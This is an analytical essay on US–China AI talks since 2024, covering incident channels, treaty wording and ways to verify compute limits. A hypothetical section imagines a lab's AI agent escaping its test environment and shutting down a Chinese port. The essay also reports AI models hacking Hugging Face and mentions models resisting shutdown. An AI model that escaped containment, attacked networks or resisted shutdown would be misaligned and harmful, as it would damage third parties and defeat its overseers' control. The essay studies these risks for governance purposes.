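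American officials later concluded that China had broken its 2015 pledge through a long-running hacking campaign. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over the campaign, which had allegedly run from 2006 to 2018, stolen data from dozens of technology companies and involved China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. If the charges are accurate, the campaign continued through the months in which FireEye recorded the fewest intrusions.

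For about a year, the two governments appeared to have an interest-based agreement that worked. In 2018, Washington imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft. The American threat of sanctions then lost force because Beijing was already being punished. This may have weakened China's reason to comply, though the charges suggest that at least some of the theft had never stopped.

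### Seven agreements compared

| Agreement | Main reasons | Limited weapons? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Both feared war by misunderstanding | No | Still used after the Cold War |
| Accident measures, 1971 | Both feared accidental nuclear war | No | Outlasted the Soviet Union |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Both feared a clash between ships or aircraft | No | Annual reviews until at least 2021 |
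| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Cost, stability and advantage, in disputed proportions | Yes | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| US–China maritime accord, 1998 | Both wanted fewer accidents | No | China cancelled meetings in 2022, and they resumed in 2024 |
| US–China encounter rules, 2014 | Both wanted fewer accidents, but China also wanted an end to surveillance flights | No | Risky intercepts increased after 2021 |
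| US–China cyber understanding, 2015 | Washington wanted less theft, and Beijing probably wanted to avoid sanctions | No | The United States accused China of violations in 2018 |

Of these agreements, only the ABM Treaty limited weapons. It shows that rivals can accept an important limit before they settle on a common doctrine, because neither government had settled on one in 1972. But a single treaty cannot show how often this is possible. Many American officials believed in the theory of stability, and some Soviet officials may have too, so the two governments may have started with some shared ideas.

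The agreements between the United States and China have fared worse than the naval agreement between Washington and Moscow. This may be because the two countries lack a common view of their relationship, but the dispute over Taiwan, the growth of China's armed forces or the difficulty of seeing what a hacker does with stolen files could also explain it. Three cases are too few to separate these causes.

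All seven cases also led to an agreement. A fair test would include attempts that failed before reaching one, such as the nuclear talks that China suspended in 2024, to see whether those governments lacked a shared concept, matching interests or a way to check compliance.

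## Whether the US–China commitments on AI have grown since 2024

After Lima, the two governments' agreement on AI consisted of one sentence about nuclear weapons. By November 2026 they had also set up a regular dialogue, promised each other a channel for incidents and, according to Bessent, agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. This record supports the expectation that narrow agreements will accumulate, but only if the later steps require more of the governments than the Lima sentence did.

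Six measures help to judge whether the commitments have grown: how much conduct a step covers, how precisely the governments worded it, whether they approved one text or published two, whether it is legally binding, whether either side can check on the other, and whether it outlasts a change of government. The Lima statement on nuclear launch scores low on most of them, because it covers one decision, defines no terms, has no legal force and gives neither side a way to check on the other. However, the two published versions nearly match, and the American policy behind them remained in place after Biden left office.

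### The restart in Beijing

Official talks on AI lapsed after Lima, and Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Asked at a daily briefing four days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date or agenda. He said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, while Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

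Biden and Xi had agreed on much the same thing at Woodside in November 2023, so in Beijing the two governments returned to where they had been two and a half years earlier. Fudan University was more positive, writing that the summit helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists saw only an "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

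### AI talks within trade talks

The promised dialogue began on 20 September in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to discuss trade. Xinhua mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end of its report. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

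Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the meeting the two countries' "first AI dialogue", although their officials had discussed AI for seven hours in Geneva in 2024. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry had more narrowly called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) also made a narrower claim, describing the planned talks as the first under the Trump administration.

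The Geneva talks were easy to forget because the delegations set up no office or working group and fixed no date for another meeting. Leadership of the talks also passed from White House technology officials and Chinese diplomats in 2024 to the US treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier responsible for trade negotiations in 2026.

The trade talks give the two governments a more regular occasion to discuss AI. New York was the eighth round, whereas the Geneva talks never had a second. The commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue within the same mechanism. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the discussion of AI, much as arms sales to Taiwan interrupted the nuclear talks in 2024. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington could strain relations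 after Shenzhen.

### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi met for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. A few hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI where it was and that this was "China's position also", adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi proposed at the meeting to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and to keep it under human control. This account does not support Trump's description of China's position.

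Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* the next day that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The White House published its fact sheet late that night, and China published its own list on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both documents.

| | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
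| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials probably agreed on the wording and then each changed the name of the technology. The two sides coordinated more closely than in Geneva, where each published its own complaint, and about as closely as in Lima.

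Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and came up with "super intelligence", which his administration uses for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, but Beijing seems willing only to report Trump's use of it, not to adopt it. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the September meeting uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, even when it paraphrases Trump. Its Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting in November had Trump calling for more cooperation on *chaoji zhineng*, or "super intelligence", while Xi still spoke of *rengong zhineng*.

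The two names do little harm while the governments are only talking, since each side knows what the other means, but they could matter a great deal in a binding limit. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. If a treaty banned "autonomous SI" from launching attacks without defining the term, a government could claim that its much simpler targeting software was exempt.

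### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology.

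After the meeting, he announced the agreement on military AI in his CNBC interview. As quoted by AsiaOne, he described it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Suppose a warship's guns fire automatically at an incoming missile. The first rule forbids this unless a person takes part, but the other two probably allow it, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. Now suppose a general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses and attacks targets for a week without human approval. The third rule allows this because a human launched the operation, but the second seems to forbid it because the software acts alone during a major action.

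China's published account of the meeting does not confirm any of the three versions. The Chinese text presents Xi's sentence on human control of AI as his own proposal, not as something the two presidents agreed on, and the sentence does not mention the armed forces. Xinhua's English version is similar but omits Trump's remark about cooperation on super intelligence. The Chinese military's English-language website carried the same Xinhua report.

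Bessent may have presented Xi's general sentence as a specific agreement, or Xi may have privately accepted a rule on military operations that Beijing chose not to publish. The rule's absence from Beijing's first account proves little, since Beijing's first account of the Lima meeting also left out military AI. The rule would also be consistent with Chinese policy, since China's 2025 white paper on arms control called for all relevant weapons systems to stay under human control.

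American officials can quote China's own published sentence on nuclear weapons from the Lima meeting, but on major military operations they can quote only Bessent.

Trump did not sound prepared to accept limits either. He warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The steps compared

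| Step | Scope | Precision | Published texts | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | One sentence without definitions | Separate but nearly identical | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Holding talks on AI | No date or agenda | Separate statements | Each side can see whether talks take place |
| New York, September 2026 | A first exchange and an American proposal for alerts | No published conclusions | Separate statements | Nothing to check |
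| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | A month for the next exchange, but no definition of an incident | Separate and nearly identical, except for the name | Each side can see whether the other attends and answers |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military operations, according to Bessent | Three versions from one official | No Chinese confirmation in Xinhua's accounts | None |

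None of these steps appears to create a legal obligation. Both September texts use the word "agree", which the State Department tells American negotiators to avoid in non-binding documents. But one text is a fact sheet and the other is a news agency's list, so they report what the governments have decided and are not themselves agreements.

Since 2024, the US–China commitments on AI have grown most in scope. They have not become more precise, and the step with the widest military scope has the weakest wording. Each government can verify only whether the other keeps its promises to hold talks.

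### How an incident channel would work

The incident channel is the most practical of the new commitments because it would give officials something to do in an emergency. To work, it needs rules for when an event is serious enough to report, how to reach someone on the other side who can act at any hour, what information that person needs, and what the two governments will do next.

| Question | What officials have said in public | Settled? |
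|---|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Both governments agreed to establish one | Yes |
| What triggers an alert? | "Serious incidents", or threats to national security in the American proposal | No |
| Who receives it? | Nothing specific | No |
| What must the sender disclose? | Nothing specific | No |
| What happens next? | Nothing specific | No |

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. About seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should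 be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models.

There is no public sign that the channel is running. Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen mention neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear from them whether the exchange due in November took place. Officials may have made unannounced arrangements. A government could have good reasons to keep a crisis line's contact details secret, but it would have less reason to hide the definition of an incident from the companies whose models might cause one.

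### A hypothetical incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Suppose something similar happened to a Chinese port. An American laboratory is testing how well an AI agent can break into computer systems. The agent gets out of the test environment, reaches the port operator's network, and shuts down the cranes. Six hours later, Chinese engineers trace the attack to computers in the United States, three hours before the laboratory notices.

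The laboratory first has to tell the American government, and officials then have to decide whether the event counts as an incident. A shutdown at a Chinese port does not obviously threaten American national security, but it may well threaten China's. If the rule covers only threats to the sender's security, no alert is due. If it covers threats to either country, the laboratory's delay has already held up the alert by several hours.

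Next, the Americans need someone to call. If the channel runs through the officials who negotiated it, the Treasury Department will contact Vice-Premier He's office. Neither repairs hacked networks, so both would have to pass the message on. A direct line between the two countries' cybersecurity agencies would be faster, but they may trust each other least, because each suspects the other's government of hacking.

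The port's engineers want to know which flaw the agent used and whether the agent is still inside their network. American companies may have the same flaw, so a full answer could help Chinese hackers attack those companies before they fix it. A vague answer would protect the companies but do little for the port. Victims can need detailed help quickly. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model against the attack because the safeguards on closed American models had stopped the team from using those.

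Chinese officials also have to decide whether to believe the alert, because an American intelligence agency that had hacked the port would have a reason to blame a runaway agent. Suppose that of 100 such intrusions, 50 are accidents and 50 are deliberate. The United States sends an alert in 45 of the accidents and, as a cover story, in 15 of the deliberate attacks. Then 45 of the 60 alerts are true, so a Chinese official who receives one should think there is a 75% chance of an accident. If the United States used the cover story in only three of the deliberate attacks, the chance would be about 94%.

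Once a channel exists, the lack of an alert also suggests that an intrusion was not an accident. In the first case, 40 intrusions come without an alert, and only five of these are accidents. The Chinese official would therefore put the chance of an accident at about 13% if no alert came, compared with 50% if there were no channel. A laboratory that was slow to report could make its own accident look like an attack, so a channel without a clear reporting duty for companies could make some crises worse.

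Both governments would benefit from using the line for small events first, to learn how honest and how fast the other is. Kelly and colleagues make a related point in their article's title, which says Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The governments would still have to agree on what follows an alert. China might ask the laboratory to switch off the model, hand over its records or pay for the damage, and the United States has not publicly promised any of these.

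### Widening or starting again

On one reading, US–China commitments on AI have widened steadily since 2024. The two governments started with nuclear launch that year and moved on to incidents and, by Bessent's account, to military operations and the testing of models. They added these topics under an American administration that had at first been hostile to AI safety as a subject, which suggests that the interests behind the talks are fairly durable. Bessent expects the widening to continue, and said in New York that the need to "engage in new areas of risk management" will grow as the technology advances.

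These developments are also consistent with the view that the two governments keep restarting the same talks. The only new requirements since November 2024 are that each government attend a dialogue and, once there is a channel, presumably send and answer alerts. Neither has to change how it builds, tests or uses AI. Some of the topics are also old. American officials went to Geneva to compare views on the technical risks of advanced systems, and an exchange on testing methods two and a half years later would repeat much of that work. That exchange also remains an American expectation, since the Chinese list mentions only risks and benefits.

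Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a different order to the UN Security Council the day before Trump and Xi met. As Roytburg describes it, countries would start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The US and China have started with the alert system. This is easier because neither has to give anything up, but for the same reason the channel is not evidence that they could agree on a ban.

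The second reading fits the record better. The number of subjects has grown, but the obligations have hardly changed, and the newest commitment is the least well documented. This does not refute the view that matching interests are enough, because the two governments' interests did not match for much of the period. The main break in the talks followed an American election, and the new administration did not want a dialogue at first. The record also does not show that a shared concept of stability would have helped, because the governments never began to dispute the terms of a limit.

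This assessment could change fairly soon if Beijing publishes the rule on military operations in its own words, or if the two governments define what counts as an incident and name the offices that handle alerts. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship, which could include AI, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

It will take longer to learn whether the new arrangements can outlast a change of government. The Geneva format did not continue after Biden left office, and all the steps of 2026 depend on the same two presidents. Trump's term ends in January 2029. The AI dialogue may have a better chance of lasting than Geneva did if by then it has met regularly and career officials in both countries have come to rely on it.

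## Whether a limit can be written and checked without agreement on its purpose

The US–China commitments on AI leave out most of what a treaty needs. To turn one into a binding limit, negotiators would have to decide what to limit, where to set the threshold, what would count as evidence of compliance, how to treat unforeseen cases and how to revise the rule. The two governments could agree on some of these points for different reasons, but on others they would probably have to agree on what the danger is. Two hypothetical rules, one on nuclear launch and one on training AI models, help show which points require that shared view.

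### The Lima sentence as a treaty article

A loose article could stay close to what Biden and Xi affirmed:

> Each Party shall ensure that only a human being decides to use its nuclear weapons.

A strict article could read:

> Each Party shall ensure that a human being orders any use of its nuclear weapons at the time of that use. Before software presents a warning or a choice of responses to that person, a qualified officer shall review the original sensor data and any responses the software has discarded.

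| | Loose article | Strict article |
|---|---|---|
| Thing limited | The final decision | The final decision, the warning and the choice of responses |
| Threshold | A person decides | A person gives the order at the time, after an officer's review |
| Evidence | Launch procedures and the equipment that releases the weapons | The same, plus the warning software, its records and the leader's briefing |
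| Unforeseen cases | Each party interprets "decides" for itself | A joint commission discusses them |
| Revision | Rarely necessary | Regular, as software takes on new tasks |

Of the three launch systems in the earlier example, the loose article would rule out only the one that fires by itself. The strict article would also restrict the software that filters warnings or ranks responses.

Matching interests are enough to write the loose article, since each government could sign it for the reasons it probably had in Lima. The strict article is harder to agree on because an officer's review takes time when a leader may have only minutes. The governments would accept the delay only if they agreed that faulty briefings were part of the danger.

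Even the strict wording leaves gaps. It doesn't mention targeting, for example, so the two governments could disagree about whether software may pick the targets once a leader has ordered a strike. A joint commission could discuss the question, but its members couldn't use the limit's purpose to settle it, because the governments never agreed on one.

Checking either article would be harder than writing it. Under the loose article, an inspector would have to establish that no program can release a weapon without a person. Watching two officers turn their keys in an exercise would show that a manual route exists, but an automatic one might exist too. To rule that out, the inspector would have to trace the connections between sensors, communications and launchers and read the software at each point. The host could still install a new program after the inspector left. Under the strict article,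 the inspector would also need the settings of the warning software, its record of past alarms and the timing of the leader's briefing.

An enemy planning a first strike would want the same information. The settings would show which signals the software ignores, the connections would show which lines to cut, and the timing would show how much time the leader would have to respond. Neither government would readily give the other this information about its nuclear command systems.

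### Why checks can defeat an agreement

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that most of the world's uncontrolled arming happens because a rival allowed to look closely enough to confirm compliance may also see things the state needs to keep secret. Weapons are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreeing to hold back. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove its compliance by allowing close enough inspection.

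An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is likely enough to catch a cheater but does not give the monitoring side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no amount of access meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, UN inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the earlier programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though its weapons programmes had ended. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

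Rivals have sometimes found ways around the problem. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit battleships without inspections because each ship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could count the hulls. In the 1980s, Washington proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty of 1987 allowed much narrower access. American officials also devised a sensor, for use at a missile factory, that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

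Nuclear command has no obvious equivalent, since satellites cannot photograph software. But Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a rule few are tempted to break needs little monitoring. If each leader wants to keep control of the nuclear decision anyway, the loose article could work without inspectors. The article would be at risk if one government began to fear that a first strike would kill its leaders, because that government might then want an automatic launcher, which the other side would have no way to find.

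Military AI may be one of the hardest technologies to limit through inspections. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies and found that limits almost always failed where a technology was hard to distinguish from its civilian version and was used throughout much of the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely at such a technology to recognise a violation, which reveals too much about other military and civilian activities. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both features, and suggest that governments make rules about behaviour, whose effects others can observe, rather than capabilities. This could work for a rule on how closely armed drones may approach ships, but it suits nuclear launch badly because the first observable violation might be a nuclear attack.

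*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning and concludes that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, but that a limit on developing superintelligence has a better chance. For now, developing superintelligence would probably require very large training runs, which are easier to detect than a piece of military software.

### A limit on training runs

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), regulators like this measure because large runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Under the EU's AI Act, developers face extra duties if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations.

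*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter rule for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. The two governments could instead agree only to tell each other before starting a run above the threshold.

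Matching interests could be enough for governments to agree to limit computation and to negotiate the initial cap. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they fear that a superintelligent AI would escape control, but they point out that governments could support one for other reasons, such as the risk of mass unemployment or war.

However, the same number corresponds to greater ability over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for any given level of ability to a third each year.

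| Years after signing | Operations that a legal run of 10^24 would have needed at signing to reach the same ability | Limit that would keep ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |

After three years, a model trained within the limit is as capable as one that would have needed 27 times the permitted compute on the day of signing. The parties would have to lower the limit every year to keep the capability of the models it allows constant. After a little over four years, the limit would fall below 10^22, where the draft requires no monitoring.

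Whether they should lower it depends on what the limit is for. If Washington signed because it feared models above a certain level of ability, it would want to cut the limit to 1.1 × 10^23 in the second year. If Beijing signed to stop American companies from using their advantage in chips, 10^24 would still serve that purpose, and a cut would only hold back Chinese engineers who had found better algorithms. Neither government would have broken the treaty or changed its mind. But if a revision needs both their votes, the limit would stay at 10^24 and soon stop doing what Washington wanted.

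Europeans face a similar choice in their own law, which allows the threshold to change but gives no formula for changing it. According to Ansari, the computation used for the leading models has doubled about every six months, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the largest models of the day. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models above a fixed level of ability would lower it instead.

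The parties could try to settle the matter in advance with an automatic cut of two-thirds a year. But algorithms are unlikely to improve that steadily, and Beijing would have no reason to accept the formula if it did not share Washington's aim. A treaty that expired each year would avoid the problem, because the parties would only need to agree on a number for the next 12 months. They would have to negotiate constantly, though, and any year's talks could fail.

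An outdated threshold would do less harm in a rule that only required notice. Too low a number would mean too many notices, and too high a number too few, but nobody would have to stop work. The two governments could revise such a rule with less at stake, though it would also restrict much less.

Unforeseen cases would arise quickly. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^23 operations to train a small model on the outputs of a rival's model, which was trained with 10^25 operations before the treaty. The run would be illegal only if the earlier 10^25 operations also counted. The two governments already dispute this practice, known as distillation, so they would probably disagree about whether the run was legal.

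A limit on computation also leaves researchers free to improve algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore considers how governments could check a ban on some of that research. Scher reports that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, for about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster that small. Researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at full scale, so that stage is easier to detect.

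Scher lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, permanent auditors inside AI companies and software that reviews the companies' code, but leaves open which research the ban would cover. Governments would have to decide that together, and it is hard to see how they could agree on which research is dangerous without some shared view of the danger.

### How much checking a pause would need

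Gan's model of a pause, in which two countries freeze their AI systems but keep adding chips, also gives a rough idea of what monitoring would have to achieve. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the weaker country at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country that starts to cheat cannot stop.

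In the main example, each government scores 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, it scores 1, because its rival starts racing too. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

That 32% chance requires more monitoring as the pause goes on, because inspectors have less time to find a secret programme before the weaker country catches up. At the start, each country loses about 0.9 points to monitoring, which is less than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. After two years the loss is 1.8 points, which neither country would accept. Gan's pause therefore stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or after about 11 if the leader needs two months to restart its own research once inspectors find a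 secret programme.

These results depend on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. Gan assumes that both put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% if they race and 10% if they pause. If one of them put the risk from racing at only 20%, its gain from pausing would fall to 0.9 points by Gan's formulas, while the monitoring needed to make it comply would subtract about 1.3. The agreement would then fail at the outset, however worried the other government was.

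As in the repeated game, the two governments need not fear the same thing. The model therefore supports the view that matching interests are enough, but only if each government seriously fears something.

Gan leaves out two things that would make a real agreement harder. Gan's cost of monitoring includes the resources it uses but not the secrets it might expose. Gan also treats AI models' capabilities as fixed, whereas legal models would keep improving under a fixed limit on computation.

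### What inspectors could see

Several of the checks researchers have proposed since 2025 would work like the sensor at the missile factory, by answering one question and revealing little else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could run an agreed test on an encrypted model. The inspectors could not copy the model, and the laboratory could not see the test questions. The chip would output only a pass or fail, with a digital signature to show that it had run the right program. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried an early version with Anthropic. Existing chips probably could not withstand a government that wants to break in.

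In another method, which resembles an audit, a laboratory declares every computation it has run, and inspectors repeat a sample on a small cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors also use power meters to estimate the chips' total work. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the inspectors can account for 7 million. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the missing 200,000 hours are enough for about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. That is too few to break a limit of 10^24 but more than enough to break the limit of 1.1 × 10^23 that Washington would want two years later, so the audit would have to become more precise as the limit fell.

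Neither government would trust monitoring devices made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from this record whether the activity was legal.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. The table combines these ratings with assessments by Baker and colleagues.

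| Method | What it could show | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performs | Up to four years to develop and four more to spread | Older chips and skilled tampering |
| Devices on the cables between chips | What the chips are working on | Not yet proven against a determined state | Undeclared sites |
| Power meters | Roughly how much work a site does | Usable now | The difference between AI training and, for example, climate modelling |
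| Cloud companies' records | Who rents how many chips | Usable now | Privately owned chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Nearly ready | Small, loyal teams |

Software can recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with 95% accuracy. But Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work, which is the case that matters for a treaty.

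Human inspectors could replace much of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could send people to count chips and install cameras immediately if they wanted to. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that inspectors who came to count chips might also learn about a site's security systems, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

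All of these methods work best at sites that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that, as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips will fail before the other checks do. Governments can track new chips because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total.

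Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 operations in about three days, and 1,000 would take about a month. A hidden site could therefore break the limit from the start. Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings for this reason. Sixteen chips would need about five years for such a run. If algorithms improved for two years at the rate in the example, the same chips could then train an equally capable model in under seven months.

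### Whether checking can replace agreement on purpose

There is a good argument that governments should focus on verification and leave doctrine alone. Coe and Vaynman point out that if monitoring reveals cheating at once, neither side needs to trust the other or care what it ultimately wants. For example, a map and a photograph were enough to show that the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk breached the ABM Treaty.

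Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the rule, inspectors mostly have to find out which models, data and code a developer used, so the same equipment could check many different rules. Two governments could build it for one narrow limit and use it for other limits later, as their interests allowed.

One objection is that the two governments would still have to agree on what to check. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, inspectors might confirm that a developer stayed below a limit on operations, but deciding whether the limit dealt with the danger would require a separate analysis. Suppose inspectors find that neither country has exceeded 10^24 operations, but in the treaty's third year a permitted model turns out to be able to design a dangerous virus. Washington demands an emergency ban, and Beijing answers that everyone has kept the treaty. Better inspections would not help, because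 the two governments agree on the facts. The 1985 dispute over missile defence was similar, because the Americans were arguing about what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed them to test, not about what anyone had built.

The reply is convincing for revisions and unforeseen cases, but it doesn't follow that the parties need a full theory of AI risk. They could disagree about causes and still agree on a list of test results that would oblige them to meet and reconsider the limit. The list might include a finding that a model helps novices make a biological weapon, or that it resists being switched off. Washington might worry about the first because of terrorists, and Beijing because of the United States.

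Such a list would be a small part of a shared risk doctrine, and easier to write than the rest. It would also depend on tests that both governments trusted. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the science of testing models was still at an early stage, and Baker and colleagues made a similar point a year later. Bessent expects American and Chinese officials to compare their testing methods in the new dialogue. They could start the list in that dialogue, although officials can exchange methods for years without agreeing on which results should worry them.
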